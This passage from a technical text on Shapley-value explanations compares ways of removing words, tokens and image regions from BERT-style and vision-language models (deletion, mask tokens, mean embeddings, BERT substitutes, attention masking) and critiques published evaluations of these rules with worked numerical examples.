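|---|---|---|---|
| Mask token | A special token that marks a hidden word | 5 words | Has a visible gap that many words could fill |
| Unknown-word token | A special token for text outside the vocabulary | 5 words | Looks as if it contained a very rare word |
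| Padding token | A special token that fills up short inputs | 5 words | Has filler in the middle, where filler does not normally occur |
| Zero embedding | A list of zeros | 5 words | Contains an embedding that belongs to no word |
| Mean embedding | The average of the vocabulary's embeddings | 5 words | Contains an embedding that belongs to no word |
| Sampled substitute | A real word, such as "really" | 5 words | Is usually fluent, but has new content |
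| Deletion | Nothing | 4 words | "The film was bad" |

Every rule except deletion keeps "bad" in fifth place and preserves the length of the text. If every word of a 300-word review is masked, the model still receives 300 mask tokens, and it could treat that length as evidence of a positive review if long reviews tend to be positive. Similarly, a black fill leaves a silhouette in a photograph.

Deletion hides the text's original length, but it moves later words forward and joins words that were not neighbours. The result may be ungrammatical, as when deleting "film" from "The film was not bad" gives "The was not bad". Deleting "not" instead gives "The film was bad", which is grammatical but has the opposite meaning. This can be worse for the explanation because nothing shows that a word is missing.

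In this literature, "zero" can mean either an embedding made of zeros or the token numbered 0 in the vocabulary. In BERT, token 0 is the padding token, and its embedding need not consist of zeros. Transformers normally block attention to padding. An explainer that inserts the padding token without this block makes the model process it like a word.

### Why the mask token is only partly familiar

BERT was trained to predict hidden tokens, usually about 15% of the text, from the words on both sides. The mask token is therefore a normal input for BERT, which has learned to treat it as an unknown word, whereas an ordinary image classifier has no such training for grey patches.

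Most classifiers built on BERT are then trained further, or fine-tuned, on labelled examples for a particular task, usually complete sentences. Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization*, left the mask token out of their experiments because they regard it as obviously off-distribution, since it never appears when the classifier is trained. That slightly overstates the problem, because fine-tuning starts from the pretrained network and may preserve much of its earlier behaviour. But fine-tuning doesn't train a classifier to score a half-masked review unless the analyst adds masked words to the training examples.

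The number of masks matters too. The Shapley formula gives every coalition size equal weight, so in a 20-token sentence, 85% of the weight falls on marginal contributions to coalitions with more than three tokens absent. Most of the calculation therefore uses more masks than BERT's inputs typically contained even in pretraining.

Most generative models have no mask token because they learn to predict the next token from the earlier ones, which doesn't require one. The *Transformers documentation* for Hugging Face's widely used library of language models lists the mask token as optional and gives BERT-style pretraining as its use. Adding a mask token to a trained model would not help, because the model would have learned nothing about it.

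By default, SHAP's text masker replaces absent tokens with the tokenizer's mask token, or with the string "..." if the tokenizer has none. The same line of code can therefore apply different removal rules to two models. An ellipsis is also ordinary text that can mark hesitation as well as omission, so "The film was ... bad" could be read as a dramatic pause. The masker can merge several absent tokens in a row into a single mask, which hides how many words are missing and shifts later words to earlier positions. It produces one version of the text for each coalition and does no averaging.

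### How the rule changes "not bad"

Take the two-word review "not bad", with invented scores for positive sentiment:

| | Deletion | Mask token |
|---|---|---|
| v(∅), neither word present | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| v({not}) | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| v({bad}) | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| v({not, bad}) | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Attribution of "not" | ½(0.35 − 0.50) + ½(0.80 − 0.05) = 0.30 | ½(0.30 − 0.60) + ½(0.80 − 0.40) = 0.05 |
| Attribution of "bad" | ½(0.05 − 0.50) + ½(0.80 − 0.35) = 0 | ½(0.40 − 0.60) + ½(0.80 − 0.30) = 0.15 |

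With deletion, "not" gets all the credit for the positive score. With masking, "bad" gets three times as much credit as "not".

Most of the change comes from the coalition in which only "bad" is present. Deletion leaves only the word "bad", which is clearly negative. With masking, the hidden word before "bad" could be "not", so the model gives a less extreme score. This difference alone would reverse the ranking. If v({bad}) rose from 0.05 to 0.40 and the other deletion scores stayed the same, "not" would get 0.125 and "bad" 0.175.

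The model uses the word "bad" even though its attribution under deletion is zero. Adding "bad" lowers the score by 0.45 when "not" is absent and raises it by 0.45 when "not" is present, and the two effects cancel.

Larger features avoid splitting phrases like this one. If "not bad" is a single feature, it makes the review more positive with both deletion (0.30) and masking (0.20). In *More Than Words*, Zafar, Schmidt and colleagues (2021) use whole sentences as features. They replace absent tokens with the unknown-word token, so their reference text consists entirely of that token. They compared two copies of a classifier that differed only in their random starting weights, and found that the most important sentences matched more often than the most important words. Sentence rankings also varied less than word rankings when they ran SHAP repeatedly on the same text.

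Using sentences rather than tokens as features also reduces the number of coalitions, which is unmanageable for a 200-token review. To compute exact Shapley values for tokens, Eggen and colleagues limited themselves to sentences of 15 tokens or fewer, and even these have up to 32,768 coalitions.

### Mean embeddings and random words

In *What made you do this?*, Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2019) looked for the smallest set of words that would lead a model to the same decision on its own. They compared two ways of hiding all the other words. Their model was an LSTM, a network that processes words in order, and it predicted the aroma rating in a beer review on a scale from 0 to 1.

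They picked a random word from a random review 10,000 times, each time replacing it with either the mean embedding of the vocabulary or a random word drawn according to its frequency in the training reviews. The average change in the prediction was −0.00070 with the mean embedding (standard deviation 0.013) and −0.00074 with random words (standard deviation 0.018). They concluded that the mean embedding is a suitable way to hide a word and preferred it because random draws take more computation and produce different results each time.

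The two rules can have similar averages but disagree on individual words. In an invented example, replacing "superb" and "stale" with the mean embedding changes a prediction by −0.02 and +0.02, while replacing them with random words changes it by +0.02 and −0.02. Both rules have an average of zero and the same standard deviation, but they give opposite signs for each word. Testing for agreement requires comparing the two changes for the same word, for example by calculating their correlation across words.

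The comparison is also easy to pass because most words in a long review hardly matter, so a random sample consists mostly of words that many rules would treat as unimportant. In the same model, masking a word outside the sets that Carter and colleagues selected had a median effect of 0.000015, compared with 0.011 for words inside them. The test also replaced one word at a time, so it doesn't cover coalitions in which the model receives a hundred copies of the mean embedding.

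The wider spread for random words may come partly from using a single draw, which adds noise that the marginal rule would average out.

Carter and colleagues also tried zero embeddings, the padding token and deletion. All three changed the predictions more, which the researchers took as a sign that these replacements are more informative to the model. That inference is reasonable for a random word in a long review, since such a word should rarely matter. A smaller change isn't always better, though, because a rule that put the original word back wouldn't change the prediction at all.

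A mean embedding has a clearer meaning in another experiment by Carter and colleagues, on networks that predict whether a protein binds to a stretch of DNA. The input uses four numbers for each position, with a 1 for the base that is there and 0 for the other three. The researchers replaced absent bases with (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25), which is roughly the mean because the four bases are about equally common. This is also the standard code for a base that the sequencing machine could not identify, so it already stands for "unknown". However, the training data did not include this code, because the researchers had removed all sequences with unidentified bases.

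### Substitutes from a language model

A random word often makes nonsense of a sentence. Kim and colleagues instead use BERT to propose words that fit, in a method they call input marginalization. To remove token i, they replace it with BERT's mask token and ask BERT how likely each word w in the vocabulary is to appear there. They then run the classifier with each candidate in place and average the results, weighted by likelihood:

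$$p(y \mid x_{-i}) = \sum_{w} p(w \mid x_{-i})\; p(y \mid w,\, x_{-i})$$

Here $x_{-i}$ is the sentence without token i, and y is the class being explained. The attribution is the difference in log-odds between the original prediction and this average. This is the conditional rule for tabular data, applied to one token at a time.

Their example is the review "It's also, clearly, great fun", which a classifier rates as positive with a probability of 0.979. Replacing the second comma with the padding token lowers this to 0.890, which makes the comma look important. Replacing it with "a" gives 0.977, and replacing it with "not" gives 0.457. But BERT assigns "not" a likelihood of 0.002, so this replacement has little influence on the average.

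BERT's vocabulary has 30,522 tokens, so to save time Kim and colleagues keep only candidates with a likelihood above 0.00001. This leaves an average of 791 classifier runs for each token and gives almost the same scores as the full vocabulary. The method extends to several absent tokens, but two absent tokens with 791 candidates each would need about 626,000 runs, one for each combination. A Shapley calculation would therefore have to sample substitutes instead.

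The attributions also depend on the language model that supplies the substitutes. Kim and colleagues explained the same BERT classifier twice, once with substitutes from the standard BERT and once with substitutes from a language model trained further on film reviews. In one comparison, the further training reduced the attribution of "film" from 0.256 to 0.007 and that of "movie" from 0.631 to 0.321. A likely reason is that a language model trained on film reviews gives these words a high probability, so it mostly puts them back.

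In their tests, input marginalization did better than the padding token and the unknown-word token. They replaced up to 20% of the tokens in each sentence, starting with the highest-ranked, and measured the area under the curve of the classifier's output. A smaller area means the output fell faster. Over 700 film-review sentences, the average area was 0.497 for input marginalization, 0.517 for the unknown-word token and 0.528 for the padding token. Input marginalization also gave lower attributions to words that people had labelled as neutral, averaging 0.053 compared with 0.175 for the padding token.

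### Testing input marginalization

Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021), in *Double Trouble*, noticed that this test used BERT to replace the highest-ranked words, just as input marginalization does. They repeated the test on BERT classifiers, added plain deletion as a fourth method, and ran a second version that deleted the highest-ranked words instead. SST-2 consists of film reviews. In e-SNLI, the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Lower values are better.

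| Data and test | Input marginalization | Padding token | Unknown-word token | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, test replaces words with BERT | 0.492 | 0.497 | 0.505 | 0.507 |
| SST-2, test deletes words | 0.473 | 0.437 | 0.446 | 0.424 |
| e-SNLI, test replaces words with BERT | 0.282 | 0.324 | 0.364 | 0.333 |
| e-SNLI, test deletes words | 0.391 | 0.280 | 0.374 | 0.251 |

On both data sets, input marginalization is the best method when the test replaces words with BERT. When the test deletes words, deletion is the best method and input marginalization is the worst. Each version of the test favours the explanation method that removes words in the same way, so neither can show which method is better. The bias remained when Pham and colleagues used RoBERTa, a related language model, to supply the replacement words.

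They then tried tests that avoid this problem. In one, they removed the highest-ranked words from the whole SST-2 data set and trained new classifiers on what was left. A better ranking should remove more of the useful words and so lower accuracy more. With 10% of words removed, accuracy was 74.6% for the deletion ranking and 76.2% for input marginalization, compared with 89.2% for random words. The difference between the two methods was statistically significant (p = 0.037) only in this one of six comparisons. One such result in six could easily be due to chance. The retraining tests therefore support the view that input marginalization is no better than deletion, but they don't show that it is worse.

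Attributions from deletion also matched the words that people had highlighted as important more closely. On a score that combines precision and recall, the difference was small for film reviews (0.534 against 0.519) and large for reading-comprehension passages of about 300 tokens (0.232 against 0.093). But these highlights are weak evidence about what a classifier uses. A more direct check was to randomise the classifier's last layer, which should change the explanations. For SST-2, 71% of the attributions changed sign with deletion, compared with 62% with input marginalization.

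Pham and colleagues trace the problem to predictable words. In a sentence about people preparing "hot air balloons" for take-off, BERT gives "hot" a likelihood of 0.9997 when the word is masked. Almost all the weight in the average then falls on the original sentence, so "hot" gets an attribution near zero even if the classifier relies on it. In general, if the original word has likelihood p, the predicted probability cannot change by more than 1 − p, because only the other candidates can change it and their total weight is 1 − p.

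BERT's first choice was the original word for 49% of the tokens in the film reviews, 60% in e-SNLI and 65% in the reading-comprehension passages, with an average likelihood of 0.81 to 0.86. At a likelihood of 0.81, the probability can change by at most 0.19. The log-odds scores that both papers report can still be large, because a fall in probability from 0.99 to 0.80 is a change of 4.6 on their scale.

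These leave-one-out methods remove one token at a time from the complete text. They use only the Shapley formula's marginal contribution for a token added last, so their results apply only partly to Shapley explanations. In the "not bad" example with deletion, leave-one-out gives "not" 0.75 and "bad" 0.45, a total of 1.20, although the two words together raise the score by only 0.30.

The objection about predictable words is also weaker for Shapley values. In the earlier example of a feature and its exact copy, leave-one-out under the conditional rule gives both zero, because each can be inferred from the other. Their Shapley values are ¼ each, because Shapley values also include coalitions in which the copy is absent. Similarly, "hot" could get some credit from coalitions that lack "air" and "balloons", but it would still share the credit with them even if the classifier used only "hot".

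Deleting a single word also does little harm, so a better substitute could improve little. Single-word deletion lowered the classifiers' accuracy by 3.5 points on film reviews, 4.9 on e-SNLI and 1.1 on the long passages. LIME deletes about half the words at once, which lowered accuracy by 16.4, 25.7 and 17.9 points respectively. Part of this drop comes from lost information rather than strange input, since people would also find half a review harder to judge.

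Pham and colleagues therefore tried BERT's substitutes in LIME, using only the most likely word for each gap. The substitutes now did better in every retraining comparison. When 30% of the words were deleted, accuracy fell to 70.8% using the new rankings and 77.5% using ordinary LIME's. Agreement with people's highlights did not improve. The LIME result is more relevant to Shapley explanations because most coalitions are also missing many words. It suggests that plausible substitutes become more useful as more of the text is removed, though Pham and colleagues did not compute Shapley values.

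### Deleting parts of a prompt

Deletion is an obvious choice for prompts to generative models that have no mask token. *llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) defines the reference as the model's response to an empty string, which is a valid input for a language model. In the paper's experiment, GPT-4.1 mini has to name the disease that a patient with certain symptoms most likely has. Each symptom is a feature, and the question around the list stays the same. With every symptom absent, the prompt would still contain the question, so the reference in this case is a patient with no listed symptoms.

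The model answers in words, but v(S) must be a number. Naudot and colleagues therefore embed each answer and measure its similarity to the embedding of the answer to the full prompt. A symptom gets a high attribution if including it brings the answer closer to the original one, even if the original diagnosis was wrong.

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can give different answers and the same coalition can have different values. The Shapley formula uses each intermediate coalition more than once, and efficiency holds because these uses cancel out when the attributions are added up. They no longer cancel if the model generates a new answer for each use. Suppose the model in the "not bad" example gives 0.35 for "not" when we calculate the attribution of "not", but 0.45 when we calculate that of "bad". With deletion, "not" still gets 0.30, but "bad"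 gets ½(0.05 − 0.50) + ½(0.80 − 0.45) = −0.05. The attributions add up to 0.25, although the score rose by 0.30.

Naudot and colleagues restore efficiency by storing the first answer for each coalition and reusing it. This also saves time: with ten symptoms, the number of model runs falls from 10,240 to 1,024. But the explanation then depends on one random answer per coalition and makes the model look more consistent than it is. Averaging several answers reduces the noise but does not restore efficiency if the explainer draws new answers for every use. Storing an average for each coalition could do both.

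They also test a method that needs less computation because it varies only a few neighbouring features at a time and keeps all the others present. With a window of three, no prompt lacks more than three symptoms, so the prompts stay closer to the original. But the results are no longer Shapley values and can violate efficiency and symmetry.

Deletion needs more care when the prompt contains a table row. In *TabSHAP*, Chaudhary, Agarwal and Alladi (2026) explain a language model they fine-tuned to classify rows written as text, such as "age:50 workclass:private". Removing single tokens could turn an age of 50 into an age of 0, so TabSHAP deletes the whole field, including its name, without inserting a mean, mode or placeholder. It leaves the instructions around the row unchanged. This avoids both the impossible people created by the mean baseline, such as the part-homeowner, and the mismatched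 rows of the marginal rule. However, a row left with two fields is much shorter than the rows in the fine-tuning data, which had up to 14.

TabSHAP defines v(S) as the similarity between the class probabilities for the partial row and those for the full row, so its scores, unlike the usual attributions, do not show whether a field raises or lowers the prediction. Suppose the full row gives a probability of 0.5 for high income, and this becomes 0.7 without one field and 0.3 without another. Both removals change the similarity by the same amount, even though the two fields push the prediction in opposite directions.

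TabSHAP's scores are not exact Shapley values either. For each field, it takes the average similarity over sampled coalitions that include the field and subtracts the average over those that don't. If the sample contained every coalition once, this difference would be the Banzhaf value. Chaudhary and colleagues then subtract the lowest score from all the scores and rescale them to add up to 1, so the lowest-ranked field always gets zero, even if it affects the prediction.

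In tests of TabSHAP, deleting fields in its order lowered the model's confidence faster than deleting them at random or in an order from XGBoost. The test deletes whole fields, as TabSHAP does, so it has the same bias that Pham and colleagues found. The XGBoost order also comes from a different model, which may rely on different fields.

### Text and table columns in one model

Some models take both text and table columns. For example, a model might predict a film's genre from its plot description, year and running time. One way to build such a model is to write all the inputs out as text and train a language model on it. Burton and Al Moubayed (2023), in *SHAP Explanations for Multimodal Text-Tabular Models*, show the problems that can arise when SHAP's text masker treats the columns as ordinary words. In one explanation, a group of neighbouring tokens ran from the running time, 98 minutes,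 into the film's rating, 6.8. Masking that group left the film with a running time of 8 minutes. The masker also gave attributions to colons and column names, which are the same for every film.

Burton and Al Moubayed's masker removes features before it writes out the text. It replaces absent words with the mask token and fills absent columns with values drawn from 100 background rows, as the marginal rule does. It always keeps column names and punctuation. It also works for models that process the text and the columns separately and then combine the two predictions.

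They compared the two maskers on 100 inputs from each of nine data sets, using four language models. For models that received everything as text, the feature rankings under the two maskers had an average correlation of 0.46, where 1 means identical rankings. Switching the language model while keeping the same masker and design gave correlations of 0.69 to 0.75. The choice of masker therefore seems to have affected the rankings more than the choice of language model did. The comparison is not quite fair, because the 0.69 to 0.75 range includes designs in which the part that handles the columns stayed the same when the language model changed.

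The new masker also gave more consistent explanations than the text masker. Burton and Al Moubayed trained one model four times on data about fake job advertisements, using different random seeds, and checked whether a simple classifier could tell the four sets of explanations apart. The new masker scored 0.853 and the text masker 0.659, where 1 means the classifier could not tell them apart. Consistency is useful, but it is not evidence of accuracy, since a method that ignored the model and always returned the same numbers would score 1.

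Using two rules in one explanation also makes it harder to compare words with columns. A word's attribution depends on how the model responds to a hidden word, while a running time's attribution depends on the running times of other films. For the same models, the new masker gave text features a larger average advantage over columns than the text masker did. An analyst who wants to know whether a model relies more on the text or the table may therefore get an answer that partly reflects the masker.

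## Blocking attention to absent tokens

In a transformer, a mask can prevent the other tokens from using an absent token, so the token doesn't have to be deleted or replaced. This works for words, for image patches in a vision transformer, and for models that process images and text together.

### How the mask works

Each layer of a transformer updates every token with information from the others. The layer first calculates a score for how relevant each token is to the one it is updating. The softmax function turns these scores into weights by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total, so the weights are positive and add up to 1. The update is a weighted average of the tokens' values, which are lists of numbers calculated from their current contents. Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*, write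 the calculation as

$$\text{Attention}(Q, K, V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}} + M\right)V$$

The fraction contains the scores, V contains the values, and M is the mask. The entries of M are 0 for tokens the layer may use and minus infinity (in practice, a very large negative number) for tokens it may not. Since e to the power of such a number is practically zero, a blocked token gets no weight and the other tokens share all the weight. Most language models already use this kind of mask to keep each token from attending to later ones.

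Suppose that three tokens have equal scores and carry the values 9, 6 and 3, and that the third is absent. (The numbers are invented.)

| Treatment of the third token | Weights | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|
| Present | ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | 6 |
| Blocked before the softmax | ½, ½, 0 | 7.5 |
| Weight set to zero after the softmax | ⅓, ⅓, 0 | 5 |
| Replaced by a mean embedding with the value 6 | ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | 7 |

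A mean embedding that replaces an absent token still receives attention weight. The amount depends on its attention score, which may differ from the original token's. The total weight on mean embeddings usually grows as more tokens are absent. For example, if 90 of 100 tokens are absent and all scores are equal, the mean embeddings get 90% of the weight.

Masking after the softmax removes the absent tokens' values without giving their weight to the other tokens, so the remaining weights no longer add up to 1. If attention were spread evenly over 100 tokens and 90 were absent, the remaining weights would add up to 0.1, and later layers would receive a much weaker signal than usual. *Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers* (Covert, Kim and Lee, 2022) notes that dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network, often works this way in vision transformers.

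The mask must apply at every layer so that the present tokens never receive information from the absent ones. Covert, Kim and Lee show that the prediction is then the same as if the absent patches had been dropped. This holds for models that predict from a single class token. If a model instead averages all its final tokens, the average must leave out the absent ones.

If only some tokens are blocked from attending to an absent token, its information can still reach the output through the others. Neo and colleagues asked LLaVA-1.5, a model that answers questions about images, 100 questions about objects in photographs. When they blocked the last token of the prompt from attending to the object's tokens and their neighbours at all layers, the model still performed at 67% of its normal level. Other tokens, such as the words of the question, could still attend to the object's tokens and pass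 the information to the last token. When they instead replaced the object's tokens and their neighbours with a mean embedding, 87% of the correct answers became wrong.

Unlike deletion, blocking can leave later words in their original positions. It also avoids using embeddings that correspond to no word. But the remaining tokens may still form an input unlike the training data, and Covert, Kim and Lee found that when a model had not been trained with blocking, the method became less reliable as they removed more image patches.

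### Six removal rules on Qwen3-VL-4B

Qwen3-VL is a family of vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in text. According to Qwen Team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), a vision encoder turns the image into features, a small network merges each 2 × 2 block of features into one visual token, and a language model processes the visual tokens together with the words. An explainer can therefore block part of an image the same way it blocks a word.

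In *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?*, Mesa-Cucalon, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared six removal rules on the 4B version of the model. They used 100 samples from POPE, a benchmark of yes/no questions about whether an object is in a photograph. The features were the question's tokens and about 16 image regions. They estimated each sample's Shapley values from 1,000 coalitions.

Attention masking stops the model from attending to absent tokens. The mean-embedding rule replaces an absent visual token with the data set's average visual embedding and an absent word with the average text embedding. Despite its name, the mask-embedding rule replaces both with the embedding of the padding token, not of a token that the model has learned to treat as a hidden word.

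The other three rules run the encoder on an all-black, all-grey or blurred copy of the photograph and take the replacement tokens from that copy. The encoder therefore never processes a photograph with some regions blacked out, the kind of input that made Jain and colleagues' ResNet predict crossword puzzles. For absent words, these three rules use attention masking instead.

To test the rules, Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues removed the whole image, kept the question, and used KL divergence to compare the model's answer probabilities with those it gave for a prompt that had no image.

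They also calculated a language-prior score, which is meant to show how far an answer depends on the text rather than the image. It uses the value function

$$v(S) = \text{KL}(p_{\text{text}} \,\|\, p_{\varnothing}) - \text{KL}(p_{\text{text}} \,\|\, p_S)$$

Here $p_{\text{text}}$ gives the answer probabilities without the image, $p_S$ those for coalition S, and $p_{\varnothing}$ those with every feature absent. The value rises as the coalition brings the answer closer to the text-only one. A positive Shapley value therefore means that a feature pulls the model towards its text-only answer, and a negative one means that it pulls the model away. The score combines the average Shapley value of the question tokens with that of the image regions:

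$$\text{score} = \bar\phi_{\text{question}} - \bigl[\ln(1 + e^{-\bar\phi_{\text{image}}}) - \ln 2\bigr]$$

In a hypothetical example, averages of 0.10 for the question and −0.60 for the image give a score of 0.10 − 0.34 = −0.24. Lower scores mean the image did more to override the text-only answer.

| Removal rule | Divergence from text-only answer | Average score | Correct answers | Wrong answers | Rank correlation with attention masking |
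|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention masking | 0.37 | −0.330 | −0.411 | +0.181 | – |
| Mean embedding | 1.38 | −0.608 | −0.662 | −0.154 | 0.947 |
| Mask embedding | 1.45 | −0.439 | −0.467 | +0.034 | 0.986 |
| Black image | 2.72 | −0.570 | −0.651 | −0.148 | 0.986 |
| Blurred image | 3.14 | −0.363 | −0.422 | +0.138 | 0.982 |
| Grey image | 3.27 | −0.426 | −0.516 | −0.030 | 0.971 |

Attention masking came closest to the text-only answer by a wide margin, although its divergence of 0.37 is not close to zero. If the text-only answer were evenly split between yes and no, a divergence of 0.37 would mean that the model gave one of them a probability of 86%, and a divergence of 1.38 would mean 98%. Part of the remaining gap may come from the fixed parts of the prompt, such as the markers around the image, which remain when the visual tokens are blocked.

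Replacing attention masking with mean embeddings nearly doubles the size of the average score, from −0.330 to −0.608. It also changes the score's sign for wrong answers, from +0.181 to −0.154. With attention masking, a reader would conclude that the model tends to follow its text-only answer when it answers incorrectly, but with mean embeddings the image seems to move the model away from that answer even in those cases.

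The sign of the score matters for the paper's conclusions. On another benchmark, wrong answers from the larger Qwen3-VL-8B had an average score of +0.046, which Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues interpret as the model relying on its language prior when it is wrong. In the POPE test, changing the removal rule moved the average for wrong answers by about seven times 0.046.

The order of the samples hardly changes. The lowest of the five Spearman rank correlations, for mean embeddings, is 0.947. Anyone who only wants to find the answers that depend most on the text could use any of the six rules.

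### How strong is the case for attention masking?

The averages in the table are inconsistent. The removal rule doesn't affect whether an answer is correct, so every row should imply the same number of wrong answers. But the row for mask embeddings implies about 6 wrong answers out of 100, the one for attention masking about 14, and the one for grey images about 19, and rounding can't explain such large differences. The averages for wrong answers also come from few samples, so the change of sign is less certain than the three decimal places suggest.

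The design of the divergence test favours attention masking. Its reference is a prompt without the image's tokens, and blocking attention to those tokens is almost the same as removing them. Pham and colleagues found the same kind of bias in tests on text.

The text-only prompt is still a reasonable reference, because Qwen3-VL's training data included plain text and prompts without images are therefore familiar to it. But in this test, "absent" means that the model received no picture. A model that receives a black picture and the question "Is there a dog?" has good reason to answer no, whereas without a picture it can only guess. The large divergence for black images may therefore arise because the model is answering sensibly about the black picture it received. Blurred images differ from the text-only prompt because they still show part of the scene.

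The divergence also doesn't predict how much a rule will change the scores. Blurred images have the second-highest divergence, but their average scores are the closest to those from attention masking. Mean embeddings have the second-lowest divergence but change the average score the most.

A Shapley calculation depends mainly on coalitions in which part of the image is present, but the test includes none of these. With 16 image regions and 8 question tokens, the test checks one coalition out of about 16.8 million. A rule that does well when the whole image is absent could still do badly when only half of it is.

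The high rank correlations are also partly built in. By efficiency, a sample's Shapley values add up to

$$\text{KL}(p_{\text{text}} \,\|\, p_{\varnothing}) - \text{KL}(p_{\text{text}} \,\|\, p_N)$$

The second term compares the text-only answer with the model's normal answer, so it is the same under every removal rule. If the image changes the answer a lot, the sample tends to get a low score whichever rule the explainer uses.

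Rules that agree on these scores may still disagree on individual tokens. One rule might give two image regions Shapley values of −0.9 and −0.3, and another might give them −0.3 and −0.9. The averages are equal, but heatmaps would highlight different regions. Testing for agreement on tokens would require comparing each token's Shapley values under the different rules.

### What the vision encoder has already mixed

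In this comparison, the mask acts on visual tokens that the encoder has already produced from the complete photograph. Attention in such encoders runs in both directions, so each patch can influence every visual token. Blocking the tokens where a dog appears does not remove information about the dog that the encoder has already put into neighbouring tokens. This problem does not arise in vision transformers used as classifiers if the explainer blocks or drops the patches from the first layer onwards.

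Several experiments show that an object's own tokens do not hold all the information about it. Neo and colleagues replaced an object's tokens in LLaVA-1.5 with a mean embedding and asked the model whether the object was in the image. This changed 15% of the initially correct answers. The share rose to 51% when they also replaced the adjacent tokens, and to 64% when they added another ring of tokens. Replacing 40 random tokens changed none of these answers.

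In *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision–Language Models*, Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig (2026) asked models to list the objects in a photograph. InternVL3.5-8B named the target object in 83% of cases at first, 33% after the researchers replaced all the object's tokens with a mean embedding, and 21% after they also replaced a margin two tokens wide. Both studies tried to rule out guesses from context by keeping only photographs in which a model failed to recognise the object when it was hidden in the image itself, with noise in one study and inpainting in the other.

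The screening may not have excluded every guess, because InternVL named only 83% of the objects even in the intact photographs. The screening evidently used a somewhat different test. But context can't easily explain why replacing the neighbouring tokens made so much difference. The encoder probably spreads information about an object, mostly to nearby tokens. These studies replaced tokens with mean embeddings, but blocking attention to the same tokens would leave the same information in the others.

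The gap left by an absent object can also give the model information. In *Grounding Isn't Knowing*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) replaced an object's tokens with a mean embedding in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The model's success at drawing a box around the object fell from 84.5% to 19.6%, but its accuracy on questions such as whether the object was to the left or right of another fell only from 96.1% to 94.8%. They conclude that the model doesn't need precise locations to judge spatial relations. It might also have used traces of the object in nearby tokens, or the patch of identical embeddings that marked where the object had been.

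An invented example shows how mixing affects Shapley values. A photograph has two visual tokens, one for a dog and one for the grass beside it, and the model detects whether there is a dog. Its output is 1 if the dog token is present, 0 if neither token is present, and 0.4 if only the grass token is present, because the encoder has mixed some information about the dog into that token. The dog token gets ½(1 − 0) + ½(1 − 0.4) = 0.8, and the grass token gets 0.2. If the explainer instead removed the dog from the pixels, and this lowered the output for grass alone to 0, the dog would get 1 and the grass 0.

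Both explanations can be correct. The language model does use information in the grass token, so 0.2 is a fair share if the features are tokens. The value is misleading if readers take it as credit for the grass itself, which a heatmap laid over the photograph encourages them to do. Removing the whole image cannot reveal this problem, because no visual tokens remain to carry the leaked information.

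### Images that enter a model more than once

A removal rule can also miss a second copy of the same region. InternVL3.5 processes a small version of the whole photograph together with larger views of its parts. When Schaumlöffel and colleagues replaced an object's tokens in both, the share of objects that the model named fell by 50 percentage points, compared with 7 to 10 points when they replaced the tokens in only one.

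Qwen3-VL has a different kind of second route. Its encoder supplies visual tokens at the input and also features that the model adds to the first three layers of the language model. In *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models*, Du, Nian and colleagues (2026) replaced the two sets of features separately and asked 1,838 questions about attributes such as colour. Qwen3-VL-32B answered 72.8% correctly with the full image, 65.4% when only the input features were replaced with means, and 43.3% when both sets were.

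A mean-embedding rule that changes only the input would therefore leave much of the image in place. Attention masking blocks both the input embeddings and the later features, because they enter at the same token positions.

Du and colleagues also compared means with zeros as replacements for features. When they replaced the input features in Granite Vision and left the later features intact, accuracy was 69.8% with means and 11.7% with zeros. In the original DeepStack model, the same comparison gave 29.4% with means and 76.1% with zeros. Neither replacement reliably lowers accuracy less than the other, even among models with similar designs.

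### Removal in other multimodal studies

Other recent Shapley studies remove features at different points. *MultiSHAP* (2025), which measures how image patches and words interact, runs the encoder on only the patches in the coalition, so the other visual tokens cannot contain information from an absent patch. However, the encoder has to run again for each new set of patches, whereas Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues encode the photograph only once.

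*Dr. SHAP-AV* (2026) studies speech recognition from sound and video of the speaker. For systems built on a language model, the features are the audio and visual tokens that the language model receives, so each token may already contain information from neighbouring moments. This matters less for the paper's main question of how much the model relies on sound versus video. If each encoder processes only one of the two, this mixing across time mainly shifts credit between tokens of the same kind.

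With only two features, the whole image and the whole question, mixing within the image has no effect, because the visual tokens are always present or absent together. Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues use this two-feature version when training models to rely less on their language prior. It needs only four model runs per sample, but it can't show which part of the image mattered.

In *A Video Is Not Worth a Thousand Words*, Pollard and Wray (2025) explain answers to multiple-choice questions about videos, using whole frames and whole words as features. They set the pixels or encoded features of an absent frame to zero and replace an absent word with whitespace. In tests of six models on four data sets, video contributed less than its share to the answers of every model except VideoLLaMA3, and a single frame typically contributed much less than a single word.

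Pollard and Wray conclude that the models underuse video. Their removal rules may account for part of the difference between video and text, since a zeroed frame still takes up space in the sequence and may look like a black picture, while replacing a word with whitespace comes close to deleting it. Neighbouring frames are also often nearly identical, so the credit for the same content is split among them. Attention masking would at least treat frames and words alike, and repeating the experiment with it would show how much of the apparent reliance on text depends on the removal rules.

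## Training or calibrating a model to accept partial inputs

Grey patches, mask tokens and blocked attention change a model's input or computation but leave the model itself as it is. Its training may never have covered inputs with such gaps. To address this, a developer can train the model on inputs with random gaps, fit a surrogate that predicts the model's output from partial inputs, or correct the model's outputs afterwards with a simple formula.

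### What an untrained response depends on

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, think a stronger argument is needed for why off-distribution inputs are a problem. The usual argument is that when the output falls after features are removed, nobody can tell whether the lost information or the unfamiliar input caused the drop. In their view, there is no ambiguity for a particular trained model, because replacing the features changed the prediction, and asking what the model would have done if such inputs had been familiar means asking about a different model.

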